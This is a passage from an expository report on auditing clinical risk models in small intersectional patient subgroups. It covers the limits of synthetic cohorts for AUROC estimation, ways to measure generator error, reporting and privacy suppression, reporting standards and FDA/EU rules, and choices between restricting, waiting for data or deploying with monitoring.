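
The flaw is that the synthetic cohort cancels out. If it gives an AUROC of 0.78 and the 17 deaths give 0.68, the correction is −0.10 and the corrected estimate is 0.68, the same as from the 17 deaths alone. Using one synthetic cohort for the estimate and another for the correction makes no important difference, because two large cohorts from the same generator give nearly the same AUROC.

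The correction works in prediction-powered inference because each reviewed patient appears in two versions, one with the true outcome and one with the predicted outcome. A lucky draw of patients affects both, and the difference removes it. In general,

variance of a difference = variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × covariance

Synthetic patients are generated afresh, not matched to individual real patients. If the real sample contains 17 deaths by chance, the synthetic sample doesn't share that chance error, so the covariance between the two samples is zero and the full variance of the real sample remains.

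An auditor might be able to create the pairing, as Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) do for text in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*. They have a language model write each synthetic text from one particular real text, so that the two resemble each other. Their estimator weights the synthetic data by how well its errors predict the errors in the real data. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the variance is that of the real labelled data alone, so in large samples including the synthetic texts does no harm.

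Their gain also depends on having a large set of unlabelled real texts. The synthetic texts help carry information from that set to the small labelled one. The intensive-care cell has no unlabelled set, because the hospital already knows who died. Where outcomes take work to establish, unreviewed patients are a valuable source of real, rather than synthetic, data.

Combining real and synthetic patients in one AUROC doesn't help much either. An auditor who assumes that survivors are easier to imitate could compare the 17 real deaths with a million synthetic survivors. This would lower the standard error only from 0.0655 to 0.0647, because nearly all the variance comes from the deaths.

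The remaining option is a weighted average of the real and synthetic estimates. The best weight on the real estimate is the empirical Bayes weight, with the generator error in place of τ. In the running example, if the generator error is 0.03 and the two estimates' errors are independent, that weight is again 17%, and a real estimate of 0.68 and a synthetic estimate of 0.78 combine to 0.76. The combined estimate has a typical error of 0.027, slightly less than the 0.030 of the synthetic estimate alone. If the generator learned from the same 17 deaths, the two errors are partly shared and the improvement is even smaller.

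*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* tests a cruder mixture, called 3S+, which adds the synthetic records to the real test set, so the weight on the real data is its share of the records. When the method tops up each group to the size of the largest, the real data in a group with 21 real people and 1,806 synthetic ones gets a weight of about 1%, whatever the quality of the generator. The results are consistent with this weighting. In one experiment with a random forest, adding the real records cut the error in the largest group from 6.1 to 2.3 percentage points, but changed the error in the two smallest groups by less than 0.1 percentage points.

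All of these methods depend on the generator error, which the auditor can't measure in the rare cell and so has to measure elsewhere.

### Measuring the generator error on shrunken cells

Large cells have enough real patients to show how wrong a synthetic cohort is. Their drawback is that the generator has seen thousands of those patients, so its error there is probably smaller than in a rare cell. An auditor can remove most of this advantage by hiding patients:

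1. Choose the largest cells, each with a few thousand patients whom the clinical model wasn't trained on.
2. In one of them, keep a random 300 patients, including 17 deaths, and hide the rest from the generator. Match these counts to the rare cell under audit.
3. Train the generator from scratch on the 300 and on all the other cells, and choose its settings without looking at the hidden patients.
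4. Generate a large cohort for the cell, score it with the clinical model, and record the difference between its AUROC and the AUROC of the hidden patients.
5. Restore the cell and repeat with the next one, ideally with several random choices of the 300.

The hidden patients have sampling error too, so the auditor subtracts it:

generator error² ≈ average squared difference − average squared standard error of the hidden patients

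Suppose eight large cells give differences of +0.03, −0.05, +0.05, +0.01, −0.03, +0.05, −0.02 and +0.03. The average squared difference is 0.00134. If each cell has 3,000 hidden patients, the standard error is about 0.021 and its square is 0.00044. Subtracting that from the average leaves 0.0009, and the square root gives a generator error of 0.03. The crossover is then about 1,400 patients and 79 deaths, as above. The auditor would use the synthetic cohort only in cells smaller than that.

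To get a realistic interval, the auditor uses the same generator error instead of the tiny standard error from resampling. The multiplier is about 2.3 rather than 1.96 because the generator error is estimated from only eight cells. A synthetic AUROC of 0.78 then has an interval from 0.71 to 0.85. This interval is 0.14 wide, a little over half the width of the one from the 17 real deaths.

However, with only eight cells, these differences are compatible with a generator error anywhere between about 0.013 and 0.067. At the upper end, the synthetic cohort would be no better than the 300 real patients. Repeating the experiment with new random subsets of the same cells shows how much the training data matter, but only testing more cells can show how the generator would perform in a new one.

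The work is manageable for tabular records: forty rounds of training would take about a day at 38 minutes each, the time for the slowest dataset in 3S Testing. Image generators need far more computation. The closest precedent for this procedure is the CompDiff experiment with missing groups, for which Ibrahim and colleagues trained 18 generators. It measured how similar the images were to real ones, not the error in AUROC. Large groups are better for this purpose than the rare ones used in that experiment, because four of the eight rarest intersections had fewer than 120 real images, too few for the team's checks on whether sample size had distorted the comparison.

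The auditor should run the simpler estimates through the same experiment, giving each shrunken cell either the average AUROC of the other cells or an empirical Bayes estimate. This takes little extra work once the patients are hidden. If the generator's estimates aren't more accurate than these, there is no reason to use it.

The procedure assumes that the generator's error in a large cell cut down to 300 patients is typical of its error in a cell that never had more. This is weaker than assuming that the clinical model performs equally well in both, but it is probably still optimistic, because a cut-down cell keeps its large neighbours. If the auditor hides most of the White women over 70, the generator can still learn from thousands of White men over 70 and White women in their sixties. Black women over 70 have smaller neighbouring cells. Only about 9% of patients in the intensive-care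 test set described earlier were Black, so most of the large cells would probably be groups of White patients. An auditor can make the test harder by shrinking the neighbouring cells too, and by including large cells where the clinical model does unusually badly, which show how the generator handles exceptions.

Neither step accounts for a failure that doesn't occur in the large cells. In the earlier example, the true AUROC was 0.68 in the rare cell and 0.80 elsewhere. The generator could do well in every shrunken cell and still give an estimate of 0.80 for the rare one, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.87 that excludes the true value.

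## Reporting groups whose performance remains uncertain

Even after an auditor has pooled hospitals and borrowed from related groups, some cells will still have an interval too wide to support a conclusion. The auditor has to publish something about them, and the hospital has to decide whether to use the model on those patients anyway. A results table helps with both tasks if each row shows how much evidence lies behind the estimate. These three rows are invented:

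| Cell | Patients | Deaths | AUROC | 95% interval | Interval method | Data source | Chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men, 51–70 | 4,200 | 231 | 0.81 | 0.77–0.84 | DeLong, logit scale | Real | Yes |
| Black women, over 70 | 300 | 17 | 0.80 | 0.64–0.90 | DeLong, logit scale | Real | Yes |
| Asian women, under 30 | 41 | 0 | Not estimable | None | None | Real | No |

Each row justifies some sentences and not others:

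| Cell | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| White men, 51–70 | "The AUROC is about 0.81 and unlikely to be below 0.77." | "The model's risk estimates are accurate for these men." |
| Black women, over 70 | "The AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.90." | "The model works as well for these women as for White men aged 51 to 70." |
| Asian women, under 30 | "None of the 41 died, so the audit can't show how well the model ranks them." | "The audit found no problem in this group." |

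The second row is the easiest to misread, because 0.80 and 0.81 look almost the same. The difference between them has a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.12, so the model could be much worse or much better for the women.

The third row can still include some information. If the model flagged 3 of the 41 survivors as high risk, its false positive rate was 7%, with a Wilson interval from 3% to 19%.

A shrunk or synthetic estimate should go on a separate line below the real one, labelled "model-assisted" or "synthetic". For a synthetic cohort, the patient and death columns should count the real patients in the cell whose data trained the generator, and the interval must include the generator's error. A note should also explain how the hospital recorded race and ethnicity. Lu and colleagues caution that hospital records often differ from how patients identify themselves.

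### Reporting, merging or suppressing a tiny cell

An imprecise estimate for a group is still worth reporting. Readers can see the uncertainty from the interval, and another hospital can combine the published estimate with its own. If the report omits the group, readers can't tell whether the auditor tested it.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold figures. If a table shows one death among a hospital's young Asian women in a given year, an acquaintance might recognise her. The All of Us programme bars researchers from reporting results for subgroups of fewer than 20 people. An auditor who applied that threshold to deaths as well as patients couldn't report the 17 deaths in the second row.

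Replacing a count of 17 deaths with "under 20" may not hide it, because readers may be able to work it out from the confidence interval. Suppose the table gives 300 patients, an AUROC of 0.80 and a Hanley–McNeil interval from 0.67 to 0.93. Only 16 or 17 deaths would produce that interval. Rounding the limits to the nearest 0.05 gives 0.65 to 0.95, which is consistent with 10 to 17 deaths. In a very small cell, the AUROC alone can reveal the counts, as it did for the eight luminal A breast cancer patients described earlier.

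Readers can also use totals to work out a hidden count. If a table hides the number of deaths among Black women over 70 but shows 40 deaths among all Black patients over 70 and 23 among the men, subtraction gives 17 for the women. The auditor then also has to hide either the men's count or the total.

These rules remove the groups an intersectional audit is meant to examine. A threshold of 20 events would have prevented publication of the 13 missed events that Lu and colleagues found in one group of Hispanic or Latino men.

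When a privacy rule applies, merging the cell with a similar one is usually better than deleting it. For example, the auditor could combine Asian women under 30 with Asian women aged 31 to 50, and the row should name both cells. The auditor should choose the merger before seeing any AUROCs, because afterwards it would be easy to hide a bad result by merging cells. The published table can mark other rows "withheld for privacy", which does not mean "not estimable". The people deciding whether to use the model need the full table, under whatever confidentiality terms the data allow.

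### What reporting standards ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist*, ask researchers to report performance with confidence intervals for the whole population and for key groups, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity. Several other items bear on small cells:

- the number of participants and events in every analysis, and the number of individuals if some contribute several records
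- a justification that the study was large enough to answer its question
- whether researchers assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups
- the reasons for using any synthetic data, with full details and code for how they were made

The checklist sets no minimum number of events, no maximum interval width and no preferred interval method. It also doesn't specifically require results for combinations of attributes. A study could satisfy the item on subgroups by reporting results by sex and by ethnicity, without reporting any for Black women over 70.

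According to Lu and colleagues, at least 15 reporting guidelines for clinical models existed by 2022, but both published and deployed models often lack many of the recommended items. Part of the reason is that audits are difficult to carry out. Theirs took 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months, and the people involved most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers. They also chose the sample size to assess calibration in all patients together. In primary care that required 176 patients, with about 35 expected events, so the intersectional groups were bound to be tiny.

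Research on fairness measures offers auditors little help with uncertainty. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) found 62 measures in 41 publications. Of the 62, only 18 were designed for healthcare, 11 compare how well a model ranks patients in different groups, and only one measures clinical usefulness. The review identifies uncertainty and intersectional groups as gaps, so an auditor who picks a measure from this literature will often have to calculate its uncertainty interval separately.

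### What regulators ask for

The main American document is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives nonbinding recommendations on what manufacturers should include when they apply to market a medical device that uses AI. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, the agency made it a top priority for the following 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

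In the draft, FDA asks for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, and for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital site and equipment. If a manufacturer claims a particular level of performance in a subgroup, the study needs enough patients in that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Otherwise it needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients, enough for meaningful results. This is sensible, since few studies could achieve good power in every subgroup, but it also lets a manufacturer avoid the stricter standard by making no performance claims about small groups.

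FDA warns in its draft that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for those patients, which may narrow the population it is intended for. The draft doesn't explain how to treat a subgroup whose result is merely uncertain.

Some types of device are subject to binding rules, such as eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, a June 2026 rule for software that takes measurements from medical images. The test data must include enough cases from important groups to characterise the estimates and confidence intervals for each. The rule doesn't limit how wide those intervals can be. It lists patient demographics as an example of an important grouping for the training data, but its examples for the test data are clinical and technical factors, such as other diseases and image settings. The label must describe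 situations in which the device may underperform, including in certain subpopulations.

Another order took effect in April 2026 for software that helps doctors judge suspicious skin lesions. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) requires manufacturers to test across age, body site and skin type, and to identify on the label any groups for whom the device has not been validated. Sensitivity must be above 90% for the lesions most likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify another figure clinically. To show this for a skin type in which such lesions are rare, a manufacturer would need at least 29 of them, even if the device missed none, for the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval to be above 90%.

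Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, when appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. The article does not specify a sample size or interval width. For AI in medical devices, this duty was not due to apply before August 2027.

None of these rules treats synthetic patients as sufficient evidence of subgroup performance. FDA comes closest to addressing the question in its draft, where it allows synthetic data in an application but asks the manufacturer to explain how they were generated and why they are fit for purpose. For a rare cell, that explanation would need something like the shrunken-cell experiment described earlier.

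### How long it takes to gather 100 deaths

The time needed is the number of deaths divided by the number expected each year. The hospital in the running example saw 300 patients from the cell in three years. At 100 patients a year and a death rate of 5.51%, it can expect 5.5 deaths a year:

| Similar hospitals pooled | Deaths per year | Time to 17 deaths | Time to 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.1 years | 18 years |
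| 7 | 39 | 5 months | 2.6 years |
| 20 | 110 | 2 months | 11 months |

The single hospital's wait could range from about 15 to 21 years by chance alone, so monitoring one rare group at one hospital won't yield a precise AUROC while the model is still in use.

It can reveal a serious failure much sooner. Take a model that prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life care. In this invented example, doctors alone would identify 40% of the dying patients in the cell, and with the model they should identify 65%. If the model fails badly in the cell and doctors trust its low scores, they might identify only 30%. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm if, after 17 deaths, doctors had identified seven or fewer of the patients who died. The alarm would sound 90% of the time if the model failed this badly, 64% of the time if it made no difference, and 4% of the time if it worked as expected.

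The test measures how well doctors and the model perform together, which FDA distinguishes from the performance of the model alone. It also requires records of deaths outside the hospital. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Californians said they would rather die at home, and a successful conversation may help patients do so. Suppose doctors identify 65 of 100 dying patients, and 20 of those 65 go home to die. The hospital's records would show 80 deaths, including 45 identified patients, so the share identified would appear to be 56% instead of 65%. Models that trigger life-saving treatment cause a similar problem, because the patients whose lives are saved are not counted as deaths.

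### Restricting, waiting or deploying

The hospital can exclude the cell, collect more data before using the model there, or use it now and monitor the results.

**Excluding the cell** protects patients from a model that may not work for them, and it fits the labelling rules for unvalidated groups. But if the model does work, these patients lose a benefit everyone else receives. In the invented example, doctors would miss 25 more of every 100 dying patients than with the model. Excluding the cell also produces no evidence, so the restriction could become permanent. It is also hard to apply to patients whose race or ethnicity is missing from their records.

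**Collecting data first** gives the cleanest evidence. The hospital can run the model silently, storing the scores without showing them to doctors, so the scores can't affect the outcomes. If the model works, 25 patients will miss the conversation while the hospital waits for 100 deaths, whether that takes one year or 18. About four will miss it if the hospital waits for 17 deaths. Scoring past patients causes no one to miss it, so this should come first if the old records contain the data the model needs. Neither approach shows how doctors will respond to the scores.

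**Deploying with monitoring** gives patients the benefit immediately if the model works. If it fails badly, doctors will identify 10 fewer patients per 100 deaths than they would without it, or about two fewer before the check at 17 deaths. The monitoring must actually be carried out, because FDA notes that users may be slow to notice a decline when a model predicts future events, since the professionals who see the prediction may not see the outcome. The panel that advised FDA on skin-lesion software suggested a similar compromise for groups with few cases, with less data before approval and more afterwards. The final order in the Federal Register requires post-market data, but FDA can waive the requirement if the earlier evidence is strong enough.

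With the invented figures, a working model helps 25 patients per 100 deaths and a failing one harms 10. Ignoring false alarms, a hospital does better on average by using the model if the probability that it works in the cell is above 10/(25 + 10), or 29%. Most auditors would probably accept those odds for a model that does well in related groups.

The answer changes if a low score leads to less care. Suppose a hospital uses the model to decide who can leave intensive care early. If a working model helps 5 patients for every 50 whom a failing one would harm, the required probability that the model works rises to 50/55, or 91%. An estimate from 17 deaths can't support that much confidence, so the hospital should exclude the cell from this use until it has better evidence.

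A hospital can also treat high and low scores differently. In the uncertain cell, a high score could still prompt a conversation or an extra examination, but doctors would not use a low score as a reason to do less. In the end-of-life example, the harm came entirely from trusting low scores, so this approach would remove most of the harm and keep most of the benefit. The hospital would still need to decide how many deaths will trigger a review of the decision, and name the person responsible for counting them.
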